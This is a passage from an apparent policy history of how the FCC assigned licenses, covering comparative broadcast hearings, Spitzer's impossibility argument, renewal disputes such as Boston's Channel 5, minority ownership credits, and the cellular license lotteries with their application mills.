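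The example also assumes agreed scores, which the FCC did not have either. Someone has to decide whether owning a newspaper in the next town should lower an applicant's score by one point or three, and stretching the scale for a factor has the same effect as giving it more weight. Commissioners sometimes disagreed about which applicant was ahead on a single factor. In a 1967 television case, Nicholas Johnson dissented from his colleagues' ranking of the applicants on integration.

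### Spitzer's impossibility argument

Spitzer thought the FCC's criteria had a more basic problem than missing numbers. He started from a 1951 theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which showed that when voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can meet a short list of conditions that most people would want a fair method to meet. Spitzer treated each criterion as a voter. Applicants rank in one order on diversification and in another on integration, and the FCC has to combine the rankings into one choice.

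Suppose the FCC compares three new applicants, A, B and C, two at a time and prefers whichever is ahead on more factors. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on diversification, B, C, A on integration, and C, A, B on coverage. A then beats B on two factors, B beats C, and C beats A. If the examiner compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C gets the license. If the examiner starts with B and C, A gets it, and if the examiner starts with A and C, B does. The outcome therefore depends on the order of comparison, which has nothing to do with the public interest.

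Counting factors is only one possible method, so Spitzer set out nine conditions to cover every method. Three concern the contest: the FCC must choose exactly one winner, at least three potential applicants must be good enough to hold the license, and any qualified applicant may compete. Under two more, the FCC may not use fixed weights or a common scale to trade one factor off against another, and it may not let a single factor decide every case.

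The remaining four are standards of rational choice. The FCC must be able to compare any two applicants and must pick the better one. The order in which it compares applicants must not affect the result. An applicant who is behind a rival on every factor must never win. If two pairs of applicants compare in the same way on the factors, the FCC must treat both pairs alike.

Spitzer (1979) proved in his thesis, *Axiomatic Analysis of Legal/Institutional Issues*, that no method can meet all nine conditions, and argued that the law or the physics of radio imposed each of them on the FCC. The D.C. Circuit, for instance, had rebuked the agency in 1977 for apparently deciding a case on signal coverage alone. The ban on fixed weights came from the FCC's own 1965 statement, which Spitzer considered binding until the agency publicly changed its policy. He concluded that "the FCC must use an illegal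 process".

Spitzer could not tell which condition the FCC was breaking, but he reasoned that it would be one whose violation was hard to detect. Most likely, he thought, commissioners used private rules of thumb to trade factors off, or they decided like cases differently. Landis had mainly wanted better commissioners, but on Spitzer's argument they would have failed too, because the requirements contradicted one another. An agency could draw lots, but if it wanted to keep choosing for reasons, it would have to adopt weights or let one factor decide.

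This criticism is weaker than the word "illegal" suggests. Commissioners who always made the same trade-offs between factors would break only one of the nine conditions, the ban on fixed weights. By that ban, the FCC may have meant only that it would not announce numerical weights in advance, since an applicant's newspaper matters more in a town with no other newspaper. If so, consistent commissioners would have broken no law. Spitzer could make a good case that applicants are entitled to know the weights, but that case doesn't depend on the theorem.

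The theorem also covers more than broadcasting. Spitzer applied it first to admissions at Harvard College, which chose most of its students on several criteria without publishing any weights. If the theorem were enough to discredit the FCC's hearings, it would discredit most hiring too. The FCC's position was harder than Harvard's because it had to give the losers a written opinion that a court could review.

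The theorem also doesn't establish how often the contradiction will affect a real case. If one applicant leads on every factor, any set of weights gives the same winner. That may explain the "tortuous argumentation" that Friendly complained of in 1962. Opinion writers tried to give the winner a preference on every criterion, or at least to play down its weaknesses, which spared them from having to state the weights.

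### What predicted the winner

Schwartz and Landis had accused the FCC of citing criteria that did not determine its decisions. By the 1970s economists were testing such charges statistically, and their results conflict. Spitzer cites a 1973 book by Roger Noll, Merton Peck and John McGowan, whose analysis of television hearings found that some qualities the FCC claimed to value had reduced an applicant's chances. The book appeared only eight years after the policy statement, so decisions made before the statement may account for some of this finding.

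Barton reached a more favorable conclusion in 1979, using a conditional logit model. This method treats each hearing as a choice among its applicants and estimates how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's chance of winning. Only the two criteria that the FCC called most important, diversification and integration, had statistically significant effects. The officials who made initial decisions also weighed the factors much as the officials who reviewed those decisions did.

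Barton's result makes it less likely that the hearings were generally just capricious. It also bears on Spitzer's puzzle. Barton's model is a set of estimated weights, and it predicted decisions to some degree, so the commissioners seem to have behaved on average as if they had weights, whatever they said in 1965. But a commission that gave diversification great weight in half its cases and none in the other half could also produce a significant effect overall, and its losing applicants would still have reason to complain.

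KPMG's *Logistic Regression Models of the Broadcast License Award Process* (2000) used the same method on 203 applications in about 60 hearings from 1978 to 1981 and 1989 to 1993. Owning other media reduced an applicant's chances in all five versions of the model, though the effect was statistically significant in only two. Applicants whose owners planned no role in the station generally did worse. Beyond that, more integration brought no measurable advantage, and neither did local residence or broadcast experience, although the FCC said it gave credit for all three.

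The number of motions an applicant filed predicted success better than most of the official criteria. It was statistically significant in every version of the analysis, though each extra motion added a little less than the one before. No applicant without a lawyer won. Good lawyers probably helped, but applicants who settled early also had less time to file motions, so the effect may be smaller than it looks.

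Applicants with more assets did better too, but this finding is less reliable because KPMG had to estimate assets for 109 of roughly 200 applications. Money could also have helped outside the hearings, because applicants were free to pay rivals to withdraw.

### Delay and expense

In the same two periods, KPMG counted 563 hearings with 1,659 applications, or about three applicants per hearing. Applicants in its smaller sample filed an average of 13 motions each, while applicants who had no rival, and so needed no hearing, averaged fewer than one.

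Figures for the average length or total cost of a hearing are much harder to find, so the best evidence comes from individual cases. In 1965, the D.C. Circuit reopened the contest for a television license in Orlando, Florida. The FCC chose a winner in 1972, but the court reversed that decision. An FCC review board issued a new decision in 1978, which the FCC set aside in 1981. In Jackson, Mississippi, a court threw out a station's license renewal in 1969, and the FCC did not pick a new holder until 1979. A nonprofit group ran the station for much of that time. Both cases went to court more than once and were probably slower than most, but they fit Blake's recollection that more than a decade was common.

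The lack of weights contributed to the delay by encouraging the padding of the record that Landis had described. Spitzer adds that examiners admitted nearly everything because they feared leaving out something relevant. The 1965 statement removed program schedules from most hearings, but applicants had as much reason as before to pile up evidence on the remaining factors.

### What the hearings could do that price could not

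Despite these faults, the criteria pursued diversity of ownership, which an auction would not. Wayne Coy, an earlier FCC chairman, argued for it in remarks that Broadcasting Telecasting quoted in 1954. He favored applicants with no newspaper or other stations because, as he read the Communications Act, Congress wanted as many different owners of the mass media as possible. He did not claim that these applicants were more likely to keep their promises.

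A price cannot easily reflect that. If a town's only newspaper bids against a newcomer for the only television channel, the newcomer will bid up to what it expects to earn from the station. The newspaper can bid more because owning the station also protects its advertising business from a competitor. Its higher bid is therefore partly a measure of the harm to the town's residents, who would gain from a second independent source of news but aren't bidding. Barton's results, and more weakly KPMG's, suggest that the hearings tended to favor applicants like the newcomer.

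Regulators can also get some of this benefit without comparing applicants. In 1975 the FCC barred new combinations of a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same community, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1978. Such a rule works equally well whether the agency holds a hearing or an auction. In a hearing, the agency can go further and prefer an owner with no other outlets to one who has several but is within the legal limits.

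That advantage lasted only until the winner sold the station. As Kahn notes, the Communications Act barred the FCC from comparing a proposed buyer with other possible owners. A group that had won its license for being independent could therefore sell to a chain that would have lost the hearing, as long as the chain met the general ownership limits.

### Credit for minority and female owners

The Orlando case also raised the question of whether diversity of ownership included race. Comint, one of the eight applicants, had two Black owners, each with about 7 percent of the stock. Both were active in the community and would help run the station. A quarter of the area's population was Black, but no Black person then owned or managed any part of the mass media there.

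The FCC gave Comint no credit for having Black owners. It said that the Communications Act, "like the Constitution, is color blind", and that Comint would have to prove that Black ownership would benefit the public. The D.C. Circuit reversed in *TV 9, Inc. v. FCC* (1973). It held that the FCC should award merit when minority ownership was likely to increase the diversity of what a station broadcast, especially of opinion, and it did not require proof of this in each case. The judges later explained that ownership was not enough without real participation in the station, and that a "merit" was a point in an applicant's favor for the FCC to weigh with everything else.

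The court had added a factor to the list, again without assigning it a weight. In a 1977 radio case in Flint, Michigan, the FCC gave one applicant a moderate preference for integration and a substantial one for Black ownership and participation, which together decided the case. The FCC had extended similar credit to women in 1975. Its review board later ruled that this credit was worth less than the credit for Black owners, reasoning that American society had not excluded women to the same degree.

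In 1978 the FCC found that minorities were still severely underrepresented in broadcasting and added two policies on the sale of existing stations. Owners who sold to minority buyers could defer tax on the sale. Owners at risk of losing their licenses could avoid further inquiry by selling to a minority buyer at 75 percent of the station's appraised value. KPMG reports that the FCC approved only 15 of these "distress sales" between 1978 and 1991.

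The FCC began to doubt the policies in the 1980s. In 1985 a panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency had no authority to give credit to women, but the full court vacated the ruling to rehear the case. The FCC then opened an inquiry into all its race and gender preferences. Congress stopped the inquiry by forbidding the agency to spend money on changing the preferences.

That intervention mattered in *Metro Broadcasting, Inc. v. FCC* (1990), when the Supreme Court upheld both the minority credit and the distress sales, five to four. The majority deferred to the joint judgment of Congress and the FCC that more minority owners would mean more varied programs. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a policy must be substantially related to an important government objective.

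The preferences did not last long. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit struck down the credit for women in *Lamprecht v. FCC*, because the FCC had not shown that women who owned and helped run stations chose different programs. The minority credit lost its basis in 1993, when the D.C. Circuit rejected the integration criterion it depended on. In *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* (1995), the Supreme Court held that federal racial classifications must pass strict scrutiny, a much harder test, and overruled *Metro Broadcasting* on that point. Congress repealed the tax benefit the same year.

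While it lasted, the credit had a clearer effect on who appeared on applications than on who owned stations. KPMG found that minorities made up 8.9 percent of the people named in contested applications and 3.8 percent in uncontested ones, when they were 23.8 percent of the population. An applicant's chances rose with the proportion of its members who were minorities. The proportion of the company that minorities owned had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was positive, and a sample of 60 hearings could easily miss a real effect.

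Applications with minority members also named about six people on average, compared with three for the rest. KPMG took this as a sign that some groups had added minority members to improve their chances, without giving them much ownership. The rule allowed some of that, since the court had thought the 14 percent of Comint held by minority members was substantial enough to earn credit. Blake, too, thought the credit had done little for lasting minority participation in broadcasting.

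## 1969 to 1996: license renewals and the advantage of the incumbent

The FCC wrote its 1965 criteria for companies that wanted to build new stations. But a license lasted only three years, and when the holder applied for renewal, anyone else could apply for the same channel. The FCC then had to compare a station already on the air with one that was still mostly a proposal.

Past hearings gave little reason to trust applicants' promises. *Comparing the Incomparable*, a 1976 law review comment, cites a sample of 35 comparative cases from 1952 to 1965. The winners had promised, on average, to devote 31.5 percent of their airtime to live local programs, but their renewal applications showed that they had delivered 11.8 percent.

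A regulator that relies on past records will renew almost every passable station, because a challenger has no record to compare with the incumbent's. If the regulator ignores records and applies the criteria for new stations, the challenger has the advantage. It can recruit local owners with no other media interests and promise them jobs at the station, while the incumbent must compete with the owners it already has.

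For years the FCC relied on the incumbent's past record when it decided contested renewals. In 1951 it renewed the license of WBAL, a Hearst radio station in Baltimore. The FCC later summarized the policy from that case as allowing a good record to outweigh a newcomer's advantages in local residence and in the integration of ownership and management. Lawyers called this credit for past service "renewal expectancy."

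### Boston's Channel 5

In 1969 the FCC did the opposite, in a case that had begun fifteen years earlier. Four companies competed for Boston's Channel 5. Silberberg (1969) recounts in *The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings* that the examiner preferred Greater Boston Television, but on April 25, 1957, the FCC chose WHDH, Inc., which belonged to the publisher of the *Boston Herald-Traveler*. The station went on the air that year.

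While the case was pending, Robert Choate of WHDH twice took the FCC's chairman, George McConnaughey, to lunch. At the second lunch, in the spring of 1956, he tried to give McConnaughey a draft amendment to a bill that would have limited the FCC's diversification policy. McConnaughey rebuffed him. Horace Stern, the retired judge who also reheard the Miami case, found no wrongdoing, but the FCC disagreed in July 1960. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Greater Boston Television Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1971), the commissioners believed that Choate had come more to make an impression on the chairman than to form one of him.

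The FCC canceled the grant but let the station keep broadcasting while it compared the original applicants again. In September 1962 it chose WHDH a second time, but gave it a license for only four months. When WHDH applied for renewal in 1963, the FCC gave rivals sixty days to file. Three did, but one failed to qualify, which left Boston Broadcasters, Inc. (BBI) and Charles River Civic Television.

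Herbert Sharfman, the examiner whom the FCC had overruled in Miami, recommended renewing WHDH's license in August 1966. He admitted that on the usual criteria the station "should have cashed in its chips and gone home before the game started". But it had given nine years of generally favorable service, which he thought a better guide to the future than its rivals' promises.

The FCC overruled him again on January 22, 1969. *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* (1969) applied the 1965 rule that only an unusually good or bad record counts. WHDH's record was average, so the FCC disregarded it, and little else favored the station. Its parent company owned the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper and two radio stations in Boston, and the owners took little part in running the station. The FCC also held it against WHDH that the newspaper had kept a leaked draft of a state crime report for several days and then printed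 it without giving the story to its own stations.

BBI beat Charles River mainly because six of its owners would work at the station full time, compared with one of Charles River's. The FCC marked BBI down slightly for claiming, without enough support, that 36.3 percent of its schedule would be live and local. Only three of the seven commissioners voted for BBI. One of them, Nicholas Johnson, said he felt "no passion" about which challenger won and that he had taken part to make up a majority.

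In May 1969, after an outcry from broadcasters, the FCC added that WHDH was not an ordinary renewal applicant, because it had operated mostly under temporary permission. The D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision on that ground in November 1970, but cautioned that treating every incumbent this way might unlawfully upset "legitimate renewal expectancies". WHDH kept litigating until its authority to broadcast ended on March 19, 1972, according to Judge Coffin's opinion on one of its last petitions. Hearst bought the *Herald-Traveler* that June and merged it with its own Boston newspaper. The FCC had justified its decision as bringing Boston a new voice, but the decision probably also helped end the *Herald-Traveler* as a separate newspaper.

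### Two views of insecurity

Broadcasters read the January 1969 decision as a threat to television licenses worth $3 billion, according to Silberberg. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the subcommittee on communications, introduced a bill under which the FCC could consider challengers only after it had refused to renew the incumbent's license. More than 100 representatives and over 20 senators supported it.

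Citizen groups attacked the bill as racist, as the D.C. Circuit later described in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971). By the groups' count, racial minorities owned no more than a dozen of the country's 7,500 broadcast licenses. Companies already held most of the good channels, so a group that wanted one had to take it from its current owner. Members of the public could also petition the FCC to deny a renewal, but a successful petition only removed the owner. A competing application also offered a replacement, so it was a more serious threat and gave the groups more bargaining power.

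The Senate bill stalled, and on January 15, 1970, the FCC issued a policy statement that did much the same thing. If an incumbent showed that its programs were "substantially" attuned to local needs and that its station had no serious deficiencies, the FCC would renew its license without comparing it with the challenger. If the service had been only minimal, the FCC would prefer any newcomer that showed it would do a solid job. Improvements made after a challenger had filed would not count, and an owner could not neglect the station for two years and reform in the third.

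The FCC's main argument was that owners would have no reason to invest in good service if they could lose their licenses despite providing it. An opportunist would do better to offer the bare minimum and take the profits quickly.

This is a good argument against taking licenses away at random. It is weaker against a contest in which better service improves an owner's chances, since that gives the owner a reason to spend more on programs. An incumbent that lost would not necessarily forfeit its studio and transmitter either, because the FCC expected the winning challenger to arrange to buy them. It would mainly lose the value of the license itself, though anyone who had bought the station from an earlier owner had paid for that value.

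Broadcasters also had political reasons to want secure renewals. In September 1972 President Nixon was recorded in the White House predicting that *The Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its television licenses. That winter, groups that included some of his supporters filed against the company's two Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company had to defend its licenses against them. The procedure that gave citizen groups leverage over broadcasters was also available to anyone with a grudge against a station's owner and enough money for lawyers.

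Johnson dissented from the 1970 statement. He agreed that an outstanding broadcaster should not have to defend its license against every "fly-by-night" applicant, and he thought the policy might push the worst stations to improve. But he compared the policy to a law that would keep new breakfast cereals off the market unless the existing ones were failing the public.

### The D.C. Circuit restores the hearing

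On June 11, 1971, the D.C. Circuit held in *Citizens* that the policy was unlawful. Under *Ashbacker*, competing applicants had a right to a full comparative hearing. The FCC's policy was to hear evidence about only the incumbent, so a challenger could not show that it was better.

Judge Wright, who wrote the opinion, also pointed to the statement's practical effect. Nobody had challenged a television renewal in the more than a year since it was issued. Preparing and presenting an application in a large market could cost as much as $250,000, and few people would spend that on a hearing in which their own merits might never come up. Wright wrote that the FCC had wanted stability but had produced "rigor mortis". He accepted that superior past service should count heavily for an incumbent, as long as the FCC weighed it against everything else.

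In *The Comparative Renewal Process* (1993), the communications lawyers Tollin and Kirk argue that the court neglected a change in the statute. Until 1952, the FCC had to judge renewals by "the same considerations and practice" as new applications. Congress then deleted that phrase, and Tollin and Kirk take the deletion as permission to judge the incumbent before considering challengers. But they also report that a congressman told a witness at a 1951 hearing that any such two-step procedure should be written into the bill to remove doubt, and Congress did not write it in. Judge George MacKinnon, who joined the decision in *Citizens*, agreed that incumbents needed reasonable stability but thought that only Congress could make the change.

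### A sliding scale

The FCC still had to decide how much a good record should count, and it did so in a dispute over Channel 2 in Daytona Beach, Florida, where Central Florida Enterprises challenged Cowles Broadcasting. The FCC renewed Cowles's license in 1976. The D.C. Circuit overturned the renewal in 1978 because the FCC had barely explained how it weighed the two applicants and had come close to presuming that the incumbent should win.

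The FCC chose Cowles again in 1981, this time considering the factors one by one. Central Florida had a clear advantage in diversification and a slight one in integration. Cowles had also broken a rule about the location of its main studio, but the FCC considered the violation technical because the company had kept a studio in Daytona Beach. The FCC gave no weight to mail fraud by related companies because it had nothing to do with running the station. In Cowles's favor, the company had carried much local programming, and ten community leaders and officials had praised it. The FCC called the case close but decided that Cowles's record outweighed the factors against it.

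In *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit accepted this method. Renewal expectancy became one factor among several, and it carried more weight when the station's past service was better. The FCC justified the credit by arguing that a challenger might not deliver what it promised, and that owners would invest more in good service if they expected a reward. It also feared that treating incumbents as new applicants would break up the industry haphazardly, since many stations belonged to companies that owned several.

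The FCC had now tried three ways of treating an incumbent's record.

| Approach | Minimal service | Solid service | Superior service |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHDH decision, 1969 | No credit; a demerit if unusually poor | No credit | Credit, weighed with other factors |
| Policy statement, 1970 | A suitable challenger wins | Renewal without a full comparison | Renewal without a full comparison |
| *Central Florida*, 1982 | No credit | Credit, weighed with other factors | More credit, weighed with other factors |

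The three approaches gave owners different incentives to improve. Under the 1969 approach, an average station gained nothing by becoming slightly better than average. The 1970 policy rewarded improvement up to the level of substantial service. Improving further protected an owner only in that challengers might choose another station. In theory, the 1982 test was the best of the three because it rewarded every improvement.

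The incumbent's advantage was hard to measure. The D.C. Circuit listed fourteen terms that the parties had used to describe the FCC's view of Cowles's service, including "solid", "above mediocre", "not far above average" and "unexceptional", and asked the FCC to explain how they differed. An owner could not tell how much another hour of local news would help protect its license.

Leaving WHDH aside as a special case, no television incumbent had ever lost its license in a comparative challenge. The judges remarked that even the worst stations were apparently "so good that they never need replacing". That record may slightly overstate how safe incumbents were, since an owner who expected to lose could settle before the decision. In June 1982 the FCC preferred a challenger to a radio incumbent for the first time since at least 1961, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that decision two years later.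 Tollin and Kirk wrote in 1993 that challengers virtually never won once the FCC had granted an incumbent renewal expectancy.

### RKO General and Channel 9

The fight over KHJ-TV in Los Angeles shows how long an incumbent could keep a station without earning much credit for its service. RKO General, a subsidiary of the General Tire and Rubber Company, had run the station since 1951. RKO applied for renewal in August 1965, and Fidelity Television applied for the channel two months later. The D.C. Circuit recounts the dispute in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1975).

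The hearing opened in February 1967. Three days later the Justice Department sued General Tire, RKO and two other subsidiaries under the antitrust laws, alleging that they had used their buying power to pressure suppliers into purchasing tires, advertising time and other products from them. Within a week, Fidelity asked the FCC to consider whether a company that behaved this way was fit to hold a license. The FCC's review board declined to make character a separate issue but allowed some evidence on the subject, and the examiner later reopened the record to admit more.

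In August 1969 the examiner recommended Fidelity, but wrote that "neither applicant is any bargain". He criticized KHJ for relying on old films and being indifferent to complaints about violence, and he suspected that Fidelity had devised its integration plan just to win.

The commissioners heard oral argument in October 1971 and then took no visible action for two years. Fidelity went to court over the delay, and the court found it unreasonable. In December 1973 a divided FCC renewed RKO's license. The lead opinion rated the two companies equal on every standard factor and broke the tie in favor of continuing the existing service. It did not hold the trade practices against RKO, because they were widespread and arguably legal at the time, and a court order had since stopped them. But the renewal was conditional on a separate proceeding over RKO's Boston station, WNAC-TV, in which the FCC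 was examining the same conduct more fully.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the renewal in 1975. By then RKO had held the channel for nearly ten years on an application for a three-year term. Federal law kept an incumbent's license in force until the FCC reached a final decision, as the judges noted in *Committee for Open Media v. Federal Communications Commission*. Delay therefore hurt the challenger far more than it hurt RKO.

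RKO fared worse in the Boston proceeding, where the FCC disqualified it. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1981 because RKO had not been candid with the agency, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene the next April (*Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet*, The Christian Science Monitor, 1982). RKO therefore lost a television license because of its character, and the FCC did not have to find that a rival would serve viewers better.

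The FCC can disqualify a dishonest owner without a challenger, but a challenger has a strong motive to look for misconduct and press the agency to act on it, as Fidelity did. This may have been the most useful thing challenges accomplished, though rivals also had a reason to exaggerate every violation they found.

### Paying challengers to withdraw

Even a challenger with little chance of winning could be expensive to fight. Tollin and Kirk quote one owner that faced challenges in Miami and Jacksonville. Its staff had to review 14,000 pages of records to answer just one of 299 written questions.

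Suppose a license is worth $40 million, a defense costs $2 million, and the challenger has a 5 percent chance of winning. The incumbent's expected loss from a hearing is the $2 million defense plus 5 percent of $40 million, or $4 million in total, so it would gain by paying the challenger anything less than that to withdraw at the start. A challenger who spent $250,000 on an application and settled for $1 million would make $750,000 without building anything. An honest challenger with the same odds, who spent $2 million on its own case, would only break even on average. The system therefore attracted people who wanted a settlement more than it attracted people who wanted to run a station.

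The FCC saw the danger in 1970 and announced, in a footnote to its policy statement, that challengers could not recover any of their expenses from incumbents, barring extraordinary circumstances. It soon made an exception for Voice of Los Angeles, which had challenged NBC's Los Angeles station before the policy changed and now wanted to withdraw. In 1972 the D.C. Circuit declared the whole statement "null and void," including the footnote.

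The Los Angeles case shows how much a challenge could be worth. In 1988 the FCC approved a settlement under which Disney bought KHJ for $324 million. About a third of the money went to Fidelity, which had pursued the channel for twenty-three years and never broadcast a program. Nothing suggests that Fidelity filed to be bought out, and RKO's misconduct had made Fidelity's claim unusually strong. But the payment could have encouraged others to file in the hope of a settlement.

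In 1989 the FCC banned payments to challengers who withdrew before the judge's initial decision, and capped payments for later withdrawals at the challenger's legitimate expenses. This removed most of the profit from filing a weak challenge, but it also meant that a sincere challenger who ran out of money early would get nothing back. The FCC separately addressed a related problem with settlements among applicants for new stations.

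Investigating a challenger's motives was a poor alternative. In 1994 Adams Communications applied for the channel of a home-shopping station in Reading, Pennsylvania. The FCC later devoted a phase of the hearing to whether Adams had ever intended to build a station or had filed hoping for a settlement.

### The end of comparative renewals

Congress abolished these contests in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The FCC now considers the incumbent alone, and may accept applications from rivals only after denying renewal. It must renew the license if the station has served the public interest and has committed no serious violations of the rules and no pattern of lesser ones.

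This was close to what Pastore had proposed in 1969, and it was a statute, which MacKinnon had thought necessary. The same act allowed license terms of up to eight years, so incumbents would also face review less often. Viewers and citizen groups could still petition the FCC to deny a renewal, but they could no longer ask it to give the channel to a better applicant.

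## 1981 to 1993: lotteries for cellular telephone licenses

In April 1981 the FCC decided to split the frequencies it had set aside for cellular telephones between two licenses in each market. The wireline license would go to a local telephone company, and the non-wireline license would go to some other company. The FCC eventually divided the country into 734 markets, which made 1,468 licenses.

That was far more than the FCC could handle through hearings. KPMG had counted 563 broadcast hearings over nine years, and at that rate one hearing for each non-wireline license would have taken nearly twelve years. So the FCC held hearings for the thirty largest markets and assigned the remaining 1,408 licenses by lottery, without judging merit and still without charging for them.

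### A faster kind of hearing

Bill Adler, who ran the FCC's mobile services division, designed a shorter hearing for cellular applicants. Gregson recounts in *Cellular licenses* that Adler dropped testimony and the pretrial exchange of evidence. The FCC would compare applicants on a few points, above all how much of the market their systems would cover. Coverage is much easier to measure than service to the public interest, so these cases show how hearings worked when the main criterion was fairly clear.

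Applicants still submitted large amounts of paper, including engineering plans, market studies and letters from landlords willing to rent out antenna sites. One company that wanted a license in all thirty markets delivered 240 cartons of binders. Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, counts 52 wireline applications and 141 non-wireline ones. The wireline applicants, which were telephone companies, usually settled among themselves. Non-wireline applicants found it harder to agree, as there could be up to eight for one license.

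By some estimates, applicants spent several hundred thousand dollars on a hearing. *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study by Bazelon, Beider and Moore for the Congressional Budget Office, reports that the hearings for the thirty markets took more than two years. Litigation over some markets lasted well into the 1990s.

The clearer criterion didn't produce clear winners. Lou Gurman, a lawyer for McCaw Cellular in four of the hearings, guessed that coverage would decide them and had engineers design systems that blanketed each area, but other applicants could do the same. Several participants remembered cases that were decided by a single antenna site. According to a column in RCR Wireless, a trade paper, the winner in Los Angeles had proposed 24 cells (areas served by one antenna site each) and another applicant had proposed 23. An extra cell on a plan is weak evidence that a company will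 build a better system.

When applicants are that close in merit, little is lost by choosing among them at random, which is why many legislators had thought of the lottery as a tie-breaker. But the FCC let anyone who could meet minimum standards enter its drawings, not just finalists.

### From low-power television to cellular

A 1981 act allowed the FCC to award licenses by lottery, but not by auction. It required the FCC to establish that applicants were qualified before drawing a winner, which would have left the agency with much of its old work. A 1982 amendment let the FCC draw first and examine only the winner closely.

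The FCC held its first drawing in September 1983, for low-power television stations, which have a short range. It continued to hold hearings for full-power stations. Congress still gave some weight to merit in the lotteries for media services, where the law gave better odds to minority applicants and to those who owned few other outlets. Weighting a lottery this way can promote diverse ownership without requiring anyone to write an opinion on why one applicant deserves to win.

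In the spring of 1984 the FCC adopted lotteries for cellular markets below the top thirty. It had already received applications for the next sixty markets from companies that expected hearings. Applications rose sharply once people knew the FCC would choose licensees by lottery.

| Markets, by size | Method applicants expected | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | Hearing | 193 |
| 31–60 | Hearing | More than 350 |
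| 61–90 | Hearing | More than 550 |
| 91–120 | Lottery | More than 5,100 |
| Last metropolitan round, 1986 | Lottery | More than 37,000 |

The count for the top thirty markets comes from Kwerel, and the other counts come from Gregson. Applications were already increasing before the switch, but they rose ninefold from markets 61–90 to markets 91–120, even though the later group had the same number of licenses and smaller populations.

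Commissioner James Quello objected to changing the rules for companies that had already applied. In *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello Dissenting in Part* (1984), he pointed out that the FCC had repeatedly promised not to use lotteries for this service. Applicants who believed those promises had paid for detailed proposals and now found they had "spent significant sums of money to speculate in ping-pong balls." He also thought his colleagues were so eager to use the lottery that they were ignoring real differences among the applicants. He accepted lotteries for smaller markets, where the systems would be simpler and nobody had yet filed.

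The D.C. Circuit (1987) upheld the switch in a case from Fresno, California, ruling that the FCC could apply the lottery to applications already on file. Quello's complaint about fairness still seems reasonable, because a company that had spent heavily on a good plan now had the same chance as one that had done the minimum.

In a typical lottery, the FCC announced a filing period, dismissed unqualified applicants and adjusted the odds for any preferences, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Raising Revenues with the Auction Option for the Telecommunications Spectrum*. In the 1988 cellular drawings, a machine picked the winning ball. Rivals could still ask the FCC to reject the winner. The main cellular lotteries ran from 1984 to 1989, and by 1991 the FCC had held one for every market.

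### Why so many people applied

The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for the cellular lotteries. Hazlett, drawing on a 1993 study he wrote with Robert Michaels, estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on them, which is about $1,250 to $2,500 per application. The 1,408 licenses drew an average of about 280 applications each. The contested licenses must have drawn more, since telephone companies often faced no rival for the wireline license. If nearly all the applications were for the 704 non-wireline licenses, each of those drew around 550.

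Lotteries could attract so many applications because people keep applying until an application is worth no more on average than it costs. Suppose a license is worth V, an application costs c, and each of n applicants has the same chance of winning. An application is then worth V/n on average, so people stop entering when V/n falls to c. At that point there are V/c applications. Since each costs c, the applicants together have spent V, the whole value of the license.

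A lottery application cost less than a hearing application, but in a letter to the FCC, staff of the FTC (1986), the federal agency for competition and consumer protection, expected extra applicants to bring total spending back to the same level. For example, if a license is worth $700,000 and each application costs $1,250, entry stops at 560 applications, when total spending equals the value of the license. If the cost of applying falls by half, the number of applications doubles and total spending stays at $700,000.

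An application fee would reduce the amount spent on preparing applications. If the FCC charged every applicant $5,750 on top of the $1,250 cost of preparing the papers, entry would stop at 100 applications. The applicants would still spend $700,000 in all, but $575,000 would go to the government and only $125,000 to preparing applications. The FTC staff considered a fee but thought the FCC would find it extremely difficult to set the right amount, because it would need to know what each license was worth. The bids in an auction would reveal that value.

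The calculation gives an upper limit on what cautious, well-informed applicants would spend, and spending in the cellular lotteries apparently did not reach it. Hazlett writes that the Treasury lost several times as much as the applicants wasted. If "several" means three to five, applicants spent between a fifth and a third of what the licenses were worth. Some people wouldn't gamble even at favorable odds, and others did not hear about the drawings in time. Licenses also turned out to be more valuable than many people expected. Early analysts had predicted only a few million cellular subscribers by 1995, but more than 50 million Americans subscribed by 1997.

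The estimate of waste is also uncertain because some applicants bought their paperwork from companies that charged more than it cost to produce. That profit only transferred money from the applicant to the seller, so it did not use up resources as an engineer's time did.

### Application mills and the rules against them

The FCC tried to exclude unqualified applicants by requiring each one to show that it had the money and technical ability to build a telephone system to FCC specifications. In response, companies known as application mills prepared engineering plans and financial documents and sold nearly identical copies to thousands of customers. The requirement should have made applications expensive for anyone who wasn't serious, but the mills kept them cheap by spreading the cost of one plan over many buyers.

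A citizen could enter only once per market. Applicants got around this limit by forming coalitions in which the winner would keep a majority of the license and the other members, sometimes hundreds of them, would share the rest. If 100 of the 560 applicants in the earlier example formed such a coalition, each would still have less than a 0.2 percent chance of winning the lottery, but an 18 percent chance of owning at least a small share of the license. Pooling made entering much less risky without changing the average payoff, which would have encouraged more people to enter.

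The FCC then banned partial settlements among applicants. Applicants who used a firm called The Cellular Corp. signed "risk-sharing agreements" instead. The firm prepared thousands of rural applications between July 1988 and January 1989. An administrative law judge called the arrangement "a massive scam" and dismissed a group of applications, but the FCC later reversed the judge and granted 19 of them, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*. Blake writes that the schemes often changed faster than the rules.

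Speculation was hard to stop because the FCC was trying to infer applicants' intentions from documents. A speculator could buy the same engineering plan as a real operator, and stricter paperwork requirements gave the application mills more to sell. Requiring a large deposit that applicants would lose if they failed to build might have worked better, but it would also have deterred small companies with little cash.

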